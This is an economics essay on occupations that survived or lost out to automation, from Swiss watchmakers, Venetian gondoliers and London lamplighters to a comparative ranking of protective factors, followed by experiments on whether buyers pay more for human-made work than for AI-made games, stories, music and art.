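Between 2018 and 2025, Swiss companies sold 31 percent fewer mechanical watches abroad and earned 28 percent more from them. Their exports of quartz watches fell from 16.2 million to 9.4 million over the same period. China dominates the cheap end of the market. In 2024 it exported 595.5 million watches at an average of $4 each, according to FH's *Horlogerie mondiale en 2024* (2025), while Switzerland exported 15.3 million at an average of $1,837.

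Jobs recovered much better than output. The industry employed 54,944 people in September 2017, according to the Swiss financial site Allnews, and 64,807 in September 2025, according to Swissinfo. The 2025 figure is nearly twice that of 1985 and 73 percent of that of 1970. In the early 1970s the industry made very roughly 1,100 watches a year per worker, and it now exports about 225 per worker. Swiss watchmaking grew because each watch became more expensive and took more work to make and sell, whereas weaving grew because cheaper cloth sold in far greater quantities.

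Some of that work is not craft. Computer-controlled machines cut most of the parts in a modern mechanical watch, and the workforce includes people who make quartz watches, cases and straps. Of the 4,414 jobs the industry added in 2023, 2,680 were administrative, according to Swiss SME Portal's *Watchmaking sees unprecedented hiring* (2024). Production jobs grew more slowly, mainly because employers could not find enough qualified people.

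Luxury demand can also fall quickly. Exports to China dropped more than a third in two years. FH's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* (2026) reports total exports of 25.6 billion francs, down 1.7 percent, while employment fell 1.3 percent. In the first half of 2026, exports slipped another 0.7 percent and employment kept falling, according to FH's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026* (2026). But exports of mechanical watches priced below 500 francs rose 23.8 percent in volume, so some buyers want the old mechanism without the exclusivity.

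### What buyers of luxury watches pay for

At the top of the watch market, companies limit supply on purpose. Luxus Plus' *The luxury watch market in 2025* notes that Audemars Piguet and Patek Philippe rely on rarity and small production runs to keep growing. Swiss law also restricts who may print "Swiss made" on a watch, so factories elsewhere can't meet the demand for Swiss watches.

Counterfeits show that much of the price has nothing to do with telling the time. In 2025 the federation had more than 1.3 million online advertisements for fake watches removed, and it puts the average price of these watches at about $200. Antwerp police seized 1,882 expensive watches during a drugs investigation, and about half turned out to be fake, tampered with or stolen. FH's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes some of the fakes as high-quality pieces with forged certificates. A buyer who wanted only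 a good-looking mechanical watch could be content with one of these. Most of the extra price of a genuine watch pays for knowing that a particular company made it and didn't make many.

Deezer and chess organisers have a similar problem, because their audiences also care about something they cannot see. The watch companies can afford enforcement. Their federation helped customs and police officers carry out 3,672 seizures in 2025 and trained more than 1,700 officers in 21 countries.

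### Venice's gondoliers

Gondolas were once ordinary transport in Venice. The usual estimate for the sixteenth century is about 10,000, though this round figure probably means only "many thousands". Steam-powered water buses arrived in 1881, and the gondoliers went on strike against them without success. The only gondolas Venetians still use are larger ones that serve as ferries across the Grand Canal. The trip takes 30 to 40 seconds, and most locals make it standing up.

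For everything else the gondola is a poor way to get around. A water taxi from the railway station to the city centre costs €65 to €100 and usually holds up to ten people, according to the news site The Local. A gondola holds five, and the city's official 2025 fares, listed in *20 Great Things to do in Venice*, are €90 per boat for half an hour in the daytime and €110 for 35 minutes after seven in the evening.

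The city also limits the number of gondoliers. Along Dusty Roads' *How to Take A Gondola Ride in Venice*, a travel blog, reports 433 licensed gondoliers and 180 substitutes who row when a licence holder doesn't. Candidates have to take a course with about 40 places a year, pass an examination and belong to the gondoliers' guild. Family connections have long helped, and the trade excluded women until 2010. Another site for visitors, Venezia Autentica, reports only 260 to 290 working boats. Licence holders may share boats, or one of the counts may be wrong. On either count, the trade is a small fraction of its former size.

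Reliable figures for gondoliers' incomes are hard to find, because they work for themselves and usually take cash. At €90 for a daytime trip, a gondolier who makes six trips a day on 200 days a year would take in €108,000, before paying for the boat, its upkeep and tax.

Part of that income comes from the limit on entry. If the city doubled the number of licences and tourists took no more rides, each gondolier would make three trips a day and take in €54,000. The fall would be smaller if some visitors now give up because no boat is available. Economists call the extra income that gondoliers earn because others cannot enter the trade a rent, and the guild has an obvious reason to protect it. Venezia Autentica argues that there are so few boats that a high fare hardly reduces demand.

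The occupation is heavily protected, but Prakash (2024) reports in *Fortune* that fewer young people are training as gondoliers, even though Italy is receiving record numbers of tourists and Venice is trying to save the tradition. Training takes time and does not guarantee a licence, and Venice is expensive to live in. If recruitment is the main obstacle, raising the cap would not add many gondoliers.

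A buyer may want a Patek Philippe watch partly because other people can't get one. But a tourist who wants to see Venice from the water would probably enjoy a gondola ride just as much if the city had 800 gondoliers, at least until the narrow canals became jammed. The limit therefore benefits gondoliers more than their passengers.

### London's lamplighters

London had 50,000 gas street lamps by the 1820s, according to *Lighting up London for 200 years*, a history by British Gas's owner, Centrica. About 1,300 remain, roughly 270 of them in Westminster, according to the local history blog The Unfinished City. British Gas had five lamplighters among its 30,000 employees in 2015, according to Michigan Public's *Carrying The Torch For London's Last Gas Lamps*. Specialist firms also look after some of the lamps, so the total number of lamplighters may be a little higher.

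Lamplighters originally walked the streets to light each lamp at dusk and put it out at dawn. Clocks inside the lamps took over that task long ago. Half of the lamps that the British Gas team looks after still have mechanical clocks, which need winding every 14 days, and the others have electrical timers, according to Taipei Times (2015). Today's lamplighters are gas engineers who wind and adjust the clocks, polish the glass and replace the mantles, the small cloth meshes that glow in the flame. The team's leader previously maintained central heating.

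Their work still draws an audience. The Star's *Shine on* (2022) describes tourists watching a man climb a ladder outside Westminster Abbey to light a lamp. The GMB union, which has an interest in the jobs and welcomed the rescue of Westminster's lamps, says thousands of visitors come to see the lamps every year. Visitors pay nothing to look, and the council pays for the lamps in its streets, so the lamplighters depend more on local politics than on visitors' money.

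Westminster City Council planned to replace its gas lamps with LEDs, but dropped much of the plan after protests. IET's *London council abandons plans to scrap traditional gas lamps for LED bulbs* reports that the council will keep 174 gas lamps and convert 94. The converted lamps will have LEDs that imitate the colour of gaslight, along with replica mantles and clocks. Few passers-by are likely to notice the difference, so the LED lamps are a serious alternative to gas.

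Of the 174 lamps, 138 are Grade II listed, so nobody may alter them without special consent. Campaigners called the London Gasketeers have been trying to get more lamps listed, and City AM's *Inside the fight to save London's gas lamps* reports that they succeeded with four in Soho. Listing doesn't protect the lamplighter's hours, though, because where the owner replaces a mechanical clock with an electrical timer, nobody has to wind it.

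Some central European cities have kept more of the original job. In Zagreb, two lamplighters look after a little over 200 lamps in the old Upper Town. In Wrocław, in Poland, a lamplighter in a black cape lights about a hundred lamps by hand near the cathedral. Brest, in Belarus, created a new post in 2009, when it put kerosene lamps on a pedestrian street and hired a man in uniform to light them every evening. The cities pay all of these lamplighters, and the attraction is watching them light the lamps, the part of the job that London automated.

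### A lighthouse keeper by law

In 1989 Congress required the US Coast Guard to keep Boston Light, a lighthouse on an island in Boston Harbor, staffed because of its history. The keeper's post therefore survived when the Coast Guard automated the lamp in 1998, although there was almost no practical need for it. Sally Snowman, who became keeper in 2003, mainly maintained the buildings and guided visitors. She retired at the end of 2023, as the Coast Guard prepared to hand the lighthouse to a new owner. The United States once had hundreds of lighthouse keepers, and Congress preserved this one post for 25 years after a machine took over its central task. It did not guarantee that the post would outlast the government's ownership of the lighthouse.

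### Can such work grow with wealth?

The table compares the four cases.

| Work | Who pays | What limits supply | Size now and at an earlier high point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss watchmaking | Luxury buyers, mostly abroad | Companies' production limits, the "Swiss made" rules, a shortage of trained people | 64,807 jobs, against 89,000 in 1970 |
| Gondoliers | Tourists | City licences and recruitment | 433 licences, against perhaps 10,000 boats |
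| London lamplighters | Councils and other owners of lamps | The number of lamps preserved | 1,300 lamps, against 50,000 in the 1820s |
| Boston Light's keeper | Federal taxpayers | An act of Congress | No keeper since 2023, against hundreds nationally |

People who expect human work to survive automation often argue that as societies get richer, they spend more on things valued for how people make them. Swiss watchmaking supports this. As its customers became richer, they spent more, and the industry hired more people even though it sold far fewer watches. Scarcity limited the number of watches, but the work that went into each one could still grow.

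But a rising price creates jobs only if some of the extra money pays for labour. Swiss watch exports now come to almost 400,000 francs per job, several times a typical Swiss salary. Some of the rest pays for gold and other materials, and some is profit that the companies can earn because nobody else is allowed to make their watches. If buyers become twice as rich and a company doubles its prices without making more watches, its owners gain even if its watchmakers don't.

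Status also limits how much the work can grow. A watch that signals wealth has to be out of most people's reach, so making it common would destroy part of what the company sells. Rich customers can bid up the price of a scarce watch indefinitely, but they cannot all own one. The revival of cheap mechanical watches suggests the work could also grow among people who like the mechanism for its own sake, though each of those watches sells for less and so pays for less labour.

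Gondoliers and lamplighters have much less room to grow. If twice as many tourists came to Venice, the existing gondoliers would be busier and might get a higher fare, but their number would not rise unless the city issued more licences and found people to take them. London would need only a handful of lamplighters even if it preserved every remaining gas lamp. Neither occupation has grown as its customers became richer, and both remain at a few percent of their former size.

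These cases also come from the small group that survived. Swiss watches had centuries of prestige, and gondolas benefit from their setting in Venice. Most outdated work has nothing that buyers would pay to keep. Nobody now hires bowling pinsetters for the atmosphere, and telegraph operators appear mainly in museums. Raffaelli lists fountain pens, streetcars and vinyl records as other technologies that found new buyers after being replaced. New niches do keep appearing, but it is unclear whether they would provide much employment. The revival of vinyl records, for example, did not restore the cinema orchestras that recorded sound had displaced.

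## What decided the outcome in each case

Gondoliers and watchmakers get much of their remaining work from customers who like an old method. Few other workers in these histories had such customers, and most who kept their jobs did so for other reasons.

### The cases side by side

The second column of the table gives the date when a machine could do the core task well enough for ordinary use, often decades after its invention. An (e) marks an estimate, such as a round number, a date inferred from a trend or a count from an unofficial source. The other entries are official counts or documented dates. The number of pilots comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Airline and Commercial Pilots*, and the number of translators, which includes interpreters, comes from the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*.

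| Occupation | Machine could do the core task | Employment peaked | Latest number | Outcome | What kept people in the role | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator operators | 1950 in busy offices | About 1950 (e) | No count; 53 or more New York buildings with manual elevators in 2017 (e) | Almost gone | Driving, doors and crowds, then the cost of conversion | Building owners |
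| Telephone operators | 1917 for local calls in large cities | About 1950, as a share of US jobs (e) | 3,500, plus 35,400 switchboard operators, in 2025 | Small remnant | Growing network, difficult calls | Telephone companies |
| Bank tellers | 1969 for cash, about 2010 for cheques (e) | About 2007 (e) | 339,200 in 2025 | Shrinking, partly renamed | Customers who came to the branch | Banks |
| Flight engineers | 1965 on short routes, 1980s on long ones (e) | No separate count | No separate count | Gone from new airliners | Federal weight rule, then union contracts | Regulators, then airlines |
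| Airline pilots | Not yet for a whole airline flight | No peak yet (e) | 155,400 US airline and commercial pilots in 2024 | Surviving, two to a cockpit | Backup for each other, two-pilot rules | Regulators |
| Radiologists | 2022 for some normal chest X-rays, not yet for the whole job | No peak yet (e) | About 10 percent more in the US than in 2016 (e) | Growing | More scans, other tasks, licences and billing rules | Regulators and public insurers |
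| Translators | 2006 for rough translations | About 2020 (e) | 73,900 in 2025 | Shrinking, many now correct machine drafts | Buyers who need accuracy or a sworn stamp | Agencies and clients |
| Cinema musicians | 1927 | About 1926, at 22,000 (e) | Practically none (e) | Gone | Very little | Cinema owners |
| Musicians of all kinds | 1890s | 2023, by headcount (e) | 230,000 in the US in 2023, with composers | Surviving, often part-time | Audiences who want a performer, worship | Venues, churches and audiences |
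| Chess professionals | 1997 | Unknown | A few dozen living on prizes and fees (e) | Surviving in tiny numbers | Audiences who want human players | Organisers and viewers |
| Swiss watch workers | 1969 | About 1970, at 89,000 (e) | 64,807 in 2025 | Partly recovered | Luxury buyers, "Swiss made" rules | Buyers and companies |
| Gondoliers | 1881 | Sixteenth century (e) | 433 licences (e) | Niche | Tourists, city licences | The city and tourists |
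| London lamplighters | Unknown | Nineteenth century (e) | Five at British Gas in 2015, a few more elsewhere (e) | Tiny niche | Campaigners, listed lamps | Councils and other owners |

The latest numbers are mostly more reliable than the peak numbers, but flight engineers have no separate figure for either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still counts "airline pilots, copilots, and flight engineers" as one occupation, with 91,010 people in US air transportation in 2025.

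The factor in the last column accounts for part of the difference in speed. A cinema owner paid the orchestra, chose the equipment and needed nobody's permission, and most of the musicians lost their jobs within about two years. But AT&T also controlled both its switchboards and the dial equipment that replaced them, and the changeover took almost sixty years. The cost of changing over mattered more. Sound equipment paid for itself in a few months, while dial equipment saved so little in small towns that AT&T converted them last. Cost is therefore also a factor, although it usually delays the loss of a job and seldom prevents it.

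### Pairs that differ mainly in one factor

Flight engineers and second pilots worked in the same cockpit for the same airlines, and federal rules and unions protected both jobs. The main difference was that second pilots were still needed to take over if a captain collapsed, which engineers could not do. Law and bargaining did delay the engineers' removal. The weight rule lasted 17 years, but that is an upper limit on the delay it caused, since some of the aircraft it covered probably needed three people anyway. The comparison cannot show how long second pilots would have lasted without a legal requirement, because the law has required two pilots in large airliners throughout.

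Cinema musicians and bar pianists had similar skills and both competed with recorded sound, but only the pianists played for customers who had come partly to hear them. The comparison makes preference for human work look more protective than it was, because most bars play recordings and the remaining pianists work in the minority where customers cared enough about live music. It shows that preference can save some of the work, but not how much.

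Comparing tellers before and after mobile banking is a better test, because the job, the employers and most of the rules stayed the same while customers stopped visiting. The main weakness of this test is that the financial crisis arrived at about the same time. Shops provide a second test of what happens when customers stop visiting. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, found that the United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, a 25 percent fall, although the economy added more than 19 million jobs. They think the likely cause is online shopping, which also created work for delivery drivers, shelf stockers and order fillers.

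Bessen cites research that barcode scanners cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19 percent, yet the number of cashiers grew after stores adopted the scanners in the 1980s. Customers staying at home threatened the jobs of both tellers and shop workers more than machines in the workplace did.

Comparing radiologists with translators is a poor test of how licensing affects jobs, because the two occupations also differ in how much of the work software could finish. The history of American medicine suggests that a licence protects jobs without creating many. Between 1910 and 1970 doctors fell from 0.40 to 0.36 percent of all US jobs, partly because medical schools restricted enrolment. The recent growth in radiologists' jobs came from the demand for scans.

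Elevator operators and airline pilots both had unions, safety rules, and passengers who might be afraid to travel without them. The rules lasted only where the machine had not met them, and an elevator is far easier to prove safe than an aircraft because it can stop and wait for help. The outcomes therefore differed mainly for technical reasons, and passengers' trust and the regulations followed from those.

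### Ranking the factors

This ranking is a judgement that gives more weight to the number of jobs than to how long they lasted. Some of the job figures are upper limits, because other factors also protected those jobs.

| Factor | How long it kept people in work | Jobs it helped to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remaining tasks | More than a century for telephone operators, and still for pilots | Hundreds of thousands |
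| 2. Growing demand | About a century for weavers, about 30 years for tellers | Hundreds of thousands |
| 3. Preference for human work | About 130 years for musicians | At most 230,000 in the US, many part-time |
| 4. Heritage | 145 years for gondoliers, about 35 for the revival of mechanical watches | At most 65,000 in Swiss watchmaking, hundreds or fewer elsewhere |
| 5. Law and liability | 17 years for flight engineers, and still for second pilots | At most about 45,000 US airline pilots |
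| 6. Bargaining power | More than a decade in some cockpits, weeks in cinemas | Unknown, probably few |
| 7. Trust | A few years for elevator operators | Unknown, probably few |

Whether a role survived depended first on whether automation left any tasks for people to do. Elevator operators had none left, so demand could not save their jobs. Remaining tasks also matter in a model by the economists Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), where automating a few tasks can even raise the demand for labour because workers spend the time they save on the others. If tasks remain, demand then determines how many workers they support.

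We are more certain of the gap between the first two factors and the others than of the order of the others. Law would move up if we attributed every radiologist's job to it. The figure of 45,000 pilots is half the Bureau's count for air transportation, and it assumes that airlines could safely fly today's aircraft with one pilot, which they can't. Heritage would fall to the bottom without Swiss watchmaking, where many workers make quartz watches or do office work.

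In these histories, no law kept a large occupation in work for long after regulators accepted that a machine could do the job. A law did keep Boston Light's keeper in work for 25 years, but that was one person. Bargaining worked best when workers could point to an unsettled safety question, as they did for the third cockpit seat in the 737. London's Victoria line may be an exception, since its self-driving trains still have operators, but the high cost of refitting an old line for driverless trains may also help explain why they remain.

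### Weaknesses of the comparison

The table has only 13 cases, while seven factors, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. Several factors usually acted together, so the pairs above can make one explanation more plausible than another but cannot measure how much either contributed. An occupation with growing demand also tends to have richer employers, stronger unions and more political allies, which makes the weaker factors look more important than they are.

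The cases are also a biased sample because they are famous, and people tend to write about dramatic endings, like the elevator operator's, and charming survivals, like the gondolier's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects some of the fastest declines over the next decade among payroll clerks (159,600 jobs in 2025), data entry keyers (131,800) and sewing machine operators (117,200). Each of these occupations is larger than Swiss watchmaking, but none has a well-known story. A random sample would include many more gradual declines like these and hardly any heritage trades, so heritage and preference probably look more important here than they are across the economy.

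Census categories can make an occupation seem to have disappeared when it hasn't, and can omit a new one for decades. Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming's blog, lists midwives among the occupations in the 1880 census that no longer exist, though nurse-midwives still deliver babies in American hospitals. According to MIT News' *Most work is new work, US census data shows*, the Wright brothers called themselves aeroplane inventors on their 1910 census forms, but "airplane designer" became a census category only in 1950. Early counts are also partly reconstructed. The Census Bureau paper *Occupational Trends in the United States 1900 to 1950* explains that its staff estimated missing figures and adjusted older ones to 1950 definitions.

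Even recent estimates of the decline in teller employment differ. Kiernan reports a fall of nearly 30 percent since 2010. The Bureau's own counts show a 39 percent fall, and the University of Michigan's figure of about 600,000 tellers in 2010 would make it 43 percent. Teller employment has certainly fallen, but differences this large are enough to change the order of occupations that declined at similar rates.

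### Other collections of histories

Other scholars' sets of cases are a useful check, but they overlap. *Four Horsemen of Technological Change* uses farmers, elevator operators, coal miners and bank tellers, and two of those four are also in the table above. Bessen also uses elevator operators and tellers. Agreement among writers who draw on the same two occupations adds little evidence.

Deming's blog series is more independent, because it covers large groups such as farmers, machinists, secretaries and managers. Farming supports ranking demand high among the factors that decided the outcome. Steam threshing machines made threshing more than a hundred times as productive, a larger gain than in weaving. But in *Forked Lightning*, Deming attributes the loss of farm jobs to Engel's law, which says that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Farm output kept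 rising, yet farming fell from more than 40 percent of US jobs in 1880 to about 3 percent in 1970.

Machinists and secretaries still exist because machines didn't take over all their tasks, but both occupations now make up a much smaller share of the workforce, as happened with telephone operators. Computer-controlled machine tools took over precise cutting, and the remaining machinists moved to programming and solving problems. Meanwhile blue-collar work as a whole, which includes construction and transport, shrank from about 40 percent of US jobs in 1960 to 20 percent in 2010, according to Deming and colleagues. Front-office jobs such as secretary and back-office jobs such as billing have each lost more than half their share of employment since 1990. Even so, almost two million secretaries still work in the United States, not counting legal and medical ones, according to Manthorpe's *The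 case of the disappearing secretary*.

Technology directly replaced elevator operators and local telephone operators, contrary to Deming's claim in the blog's opening essay that no technology has yet directly substituted for a human worker. The essay's emphasis on slow adoption holds up better. It cites research by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who found that countries adopted new technologies an average of about 45 years after their invention. Elevators and telephones fit that pattern, but sound film was adopted much faster.

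None of these collections covers trust, heritage or bargaining in much detail, so the lower half of the ranking is based almost entirely on the famous cases.

Bessen's statistics suggest that the outcome also depends on whether another occupation gets the new tool, which the ranking leaves out. Using data on US occupations from 1980 to 2013, he found that an occupation with average computer use grew about 1.7 percent a year faster than it would have without computers. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers, and the combined effect was only about 0.45 percent a year. These are associations, and employers may have bought more computers for occupations that were already growing. Still, they fit the case of the typesetters, who lost their work to designers with page-layout software. An occupation that gets the tool may not keep its advantage, either.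 By 2025 the United States had only 4,600 desktop publishers, the specialists who use such software.

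## Whether buyers pay more for a human

Musicians and watchmakers kept some customers after machines could do the core of their work. Those histories don't show how much such customers would pay for a person's work if the machine's were equally good, because price, quality and fashion changed at the same time. Researchers can test this more directly by selling similar or identical products under different labels.

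### What "people prefer humans" can mean

Some buyers choose a person because they expect better work. Others value the human origin itself. Ozimek's essay for the Economic Innovation Group mentions a $2 million painting that turned out in 2008 not to be by Picasso. The painting was a perfect visual copy, but its owner was unhappy. Still others think it is wrong for a machine to do certain kinds of work, however well it does them.

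| Why buyers prefer a person | How a study can isolate it | What happens as machines improve |
|---|---|---|
| They expect better quality | Let them try the product without knowing who made it | The preference fades |
| They value the human origin | Sell identical items for real money under different labels | The preference stays, and may grow if human work becomes scarce |
| They object morally | Ask whether they would accept a machine that is better and cheaper | The preference stays until attitudes change |

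The tests are harder to interpret in practice because an AI label can lower ratings by changing beliefs about quality. A reader who learns that AI wrote a poem, for example, may decide the poem is worse than it seemed.

### A market for games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a small market for computer games with 1,025 American participants. Each of 296 amateurs started from a plain game, such as one resembling Pong, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. Another 180 producers worked in creative industries, as game developers, graphic designers or content creators. They competed against a language model that sent a single instruction to the same coding agent and never tested the result. AI wrote all the code, so the contest was over who had better ideas.

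Buyers tried each game and named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A random price then determined whether they paid, so they had no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them. Producers earned whatever the buyers offered.

Buyers offered the most for the AI's games. When the amateurs acted as buyers, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for each other's. A separate group of 549 buyers also offered more for the AI's games than for the professionals', but the gap was 0.16 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much offers varied. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. One likely reason is that the AI supplied more ideas. Its instruction averaged 235 words, while the professionals' three instructions together averaged 89. People who had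 watched the AI design a game made better games afterwards, but buyers still offered less for them than for the AI's.

The producers didn't expect this. Amateurs predicted that their own game would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. They reversed their predictions as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

To test whether buyers value human origin, Conlon and Schwardmann told some of them whether a person or an AI had designed each game. Buyers who weren't told offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's, and those who were told offered 6.0 cents more. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money made no difference either. Buyers also couldn't tell the AI's games from people's. On average, they put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for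 people's.

These results don't rule out a modest premium. Within the margin of error, disclosure could have been worth up to about 7 cents to human designers, nearly a fifth of the average offer for their games. Buyers also had nothing to keep or show to anyone. The "human" label described a participant "who worked with an AI", so the experiment didn't test games made without AI.

### The same work under different labels

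In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of an established author. Half believed the author had written it, and half knew that ChatGPT had. Partway through, the readers said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing, to read the ending. Those who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but both groups offered about 18 cents on average, with a difference of only 0.2 cents between them. The difference in typing time was also negligible.

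The label may still affect payment. Across the experiment, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an offer 4.8 cents higher. At that rate, the lower ratings would have reduced offers by about 1.3 cents, which is too little for a study of this size to detect.

Labels matter more for some goods than for others. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found that listeners were keener to replay AI-generated songs than human-made ones. Listeners who knew that AI had made the songs were less keen to replay them and less willing to pay, mainly when the songs were pop. In a separate experiment with electronic dance music, the label made no difference to ratings.

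The clearest sign that buyers pay more for human work comes from art prints. The economists Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for prints with different amounts of AI involvement. *What will be scarce?*, by Imas, reports that human-made prints gained 44 percent in value when only one copy existed instead of many, while AI-generated prints gained 21 percent. Imas thinks bidders assume that an AI could always make another. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) reports that in this research even slight AI involvement lowered the value disproportionately. If game buyers think the same way, they may have already regarded the human designers' games as AI products.

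The type of good may explain much of the variation. Knowledge at Wharton summarises studies by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni of when people prefer human to robotic labour. When glasses cost the same, participants preferred machine-made lenses, which they expected to be more uniform, but overwhelmingly preferred frames made by people, because they wanted unusual frames. In another study, participants chose whether a person or a robot supervised by a person would apply or remove a tattoo. They leaned towards the person in both cases, but were much more open to a robot for the removal, even though the researchers had promised identical results. Puntoni concludes that people value human labour most in things that express who they are. These were survey choices, so they don't show how much extra anyone would pay.

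The size of the effect also depends on what people compare. In research described by Columbia Business School, C. Blaine Horton Jr. and Sheena Iyengar found that people valued art labelled as AI-made 62 percent less than art labelled as human-made. But the human label raised the value only when AI-labelled art appeared next to it. A shopper looking at a single picture may not think about its origin. MIT Sloan reports research in which naming the source raised ratings of human-written content without lowering ratings of AI-written content. People in that research who didn't know the source preferred the AI's content. This suggests that a label can help human sellers even if buyers have nothing against AI.

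### Why people say more than they pay

In *Struggle Premium*, a 2026 survey, 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Abel and Johnson compared such statements with behaviour. Of their readers, 36.6 percent said they would have paid more for a story written by a human. These readers rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it was labelled as AI, but they offered about the same amount for the ending with or without the label.

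People can say they would pay more without spending anything, and saying so is a way to support something they believe in. Many of these readers said human writing was more meaningful or that they cared about writers' livelihoods, and they may well have been sincere. But the question also drew their attention to the author, whereas the offer had them decide whether they wanted to know how the story ended.

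Private offers could also understate what people pay in public. Abel and Johnson point out that some buyers might pay extra to be seen supporting human writers. Luxury watches sell partly because other people recognise them, and an anonymous online experiment leaves out that motive.

*Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for an auction of art prints and mugs printed with haiku, has one of the better designs. The researchers first remove items whose origin people can guess, then match human and AI items on appeal. Bidders use real money, and each learns about only one kind of origin, so they don't compare the two. An earlier laboratory study by three of the researchers, Lane, Pickard and Walker, found that consumers were indifferent between human and AI production.

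### Work the public wants to reserve for people

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with the AI of the time, and 58 percent if AI did the job better and more cheaply than people. Some of the initial resistance was therefore about performance or cost.

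Another 12 percent of occupations remained off-limits because people thought automating them was morally wrong. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores on a repugnance scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64, and athletes 5.52. File clerks scored 2.17 and switchboard operators 2.52.

That leaves about 30 percent of occupations that the public neither wanted to automate nor considered morally off-limits. The 12 percent is a share of occupations, not of workers, so we can't use it to estimate how many jobs the objection could protect. About 25 people rated each occupation, which is enough to separate clear cases like clergy and file clerks but not to classify every occupation near the boundary.

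Moral objections may also weaken once a useful product is available. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a study in which most American opponents of AI said their views wouldn't change even if it proved safe and beneficial, but they gave up nothing by saying so. McGurk and Khachaturov note that people already form emotional bonds with companion chatbots, especially where they have no human alternative. A person may believe that therapists should be human and still use a chatbot when no therapist is available.

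### Waiters, cashiers and baristas

Ozimek's strongest example from ordinary services is the restaurant tablet. Ziosk introduced its tablets at 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013, and customers in thousands of restaurants can now order and pay by tablet. Yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, slightly below the peak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 2.3 million waiter jobs, because some waiters have more than one, and projects a 1 percent decline over the next decade.

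Ozimek says the waiter's job has been fully automated on paper, but a tablet doesn't carry plates, refill glasses or clear tables. Most of these jobs are better evidence that machines leave some tasks undone than that customers prefer humans. Still, a tablet that takes orders and payments should have reduced the number of waiters each restaurant needs unless customers wanted the attention, so his argument has some force. At Olive Garden, customers have a tablet, but a waiter still greets them and offers to take the order. Expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets and often employ extra staff to pull out chairs or advise on wine.

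Self-checkout is an even weaker test, because customers do much of the cashier's work themselves. Ozimek notes that it has not replaced the country's 3.2 million cashiers, but someone who queues for a cashier may simply not want to scan and bag a week's groceries.

Imas reports that Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making and ran its shops with fewer workers, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer. This is the company's own account, and the extra baristas arrived along with the better seats, so we can't tell how much the human contact contributed.

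On CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D models, one in six uploaded models is AI-generated, but such models made up 2.6 percent of sales and $1 of every $90 in revenue between June 2025 and May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By those figures, AI-generated models sold for about 40 percent as much as the others, on average. Buyers may be paying more for human work, but poor quality could also explain the gap, since the buyers include architects and game designers who need models that work in their projects.

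### Does the preference fade?

No published study seems to have followed the same buyers for years as they got used to AI. Friedrichsen and colleagues surveyed attitudes in 2018 and 2021 and found that most people were not averse to AI-generated music. In their 2024 experiment, people were willing to pay less for music when the use of AI was disclosed. The surveys and the experiment used methods too different to show a trend, but the preference for human music doesn't seem to have faded as AI music spread.

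People who know more about AI aren't clearly more accepting of it. Abel and Johnson found that the label's effect didn't depend on familiarity with AI. In experiments described in Scientific American, people who learned how AI art is made became less morally comfortable with it, and hearing that a work had been successful didn't change their minds.

People distrusted automatic elevators and ATMs at first, mainly because they doubted the machines would serve them well, but that distrust faded. By contrast, people still pay to hear live music. This suggests that a preference for humans fades with experience when it is based on expected quality, but can last when it comes from a desire to watch or deal with a person. Puntoni thinks this desire may even strengthen as machines do more.

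### Proving that a person did the work

As with songs on streaming services, people often can't tell whether a person made a picture. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether 50 pictures were human-made or AI-generated. The median score was 60 percent, when guessing would give 50. People thought their favourite picture was human-made 77 percent of the time, while others thought this of the same pictures only 55 percent of the time. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI-generated favourite that they thought a person had made.

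Without proof that a person did the work, sellers of good AI work can collect the premium meant for people. Software that detects AI-written text is not reliable enough to prevent this. Content Credentials is a technical standard for attaching a secure record to a file. The record can show the file's editing history and any use of AI, but McGurk and Khachaturov argue that it doesn't show whether a person's judgement was an essential part of what the buyer paid for.

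One proposal is to certify the work itself, by stating who made the final decisions, who is liable and which stages AI carried out. Workers would be able to take their certificates from one platform to another, because otherwise a platform could keep the extra money buyers pay for human work. The system would also confirm a person's role without constantly monitoring them, and outsiders would audit any score that ranks workers by how human they seem. Certification could still be too expensive for the low-paid care workers whose work depends most on human contact.

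A certificate that accurately reports AI use may also lower the price. If even slight AI involvement puts buyers off, an illustrator who admits to using AI for a rough sketch could lose much of the premium for human work. Illustrators would then have a reason to hide their use of AI, and certifiers would need to check claims that are hard to verify without watching people work.

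## Work that law and liability reserve for humans

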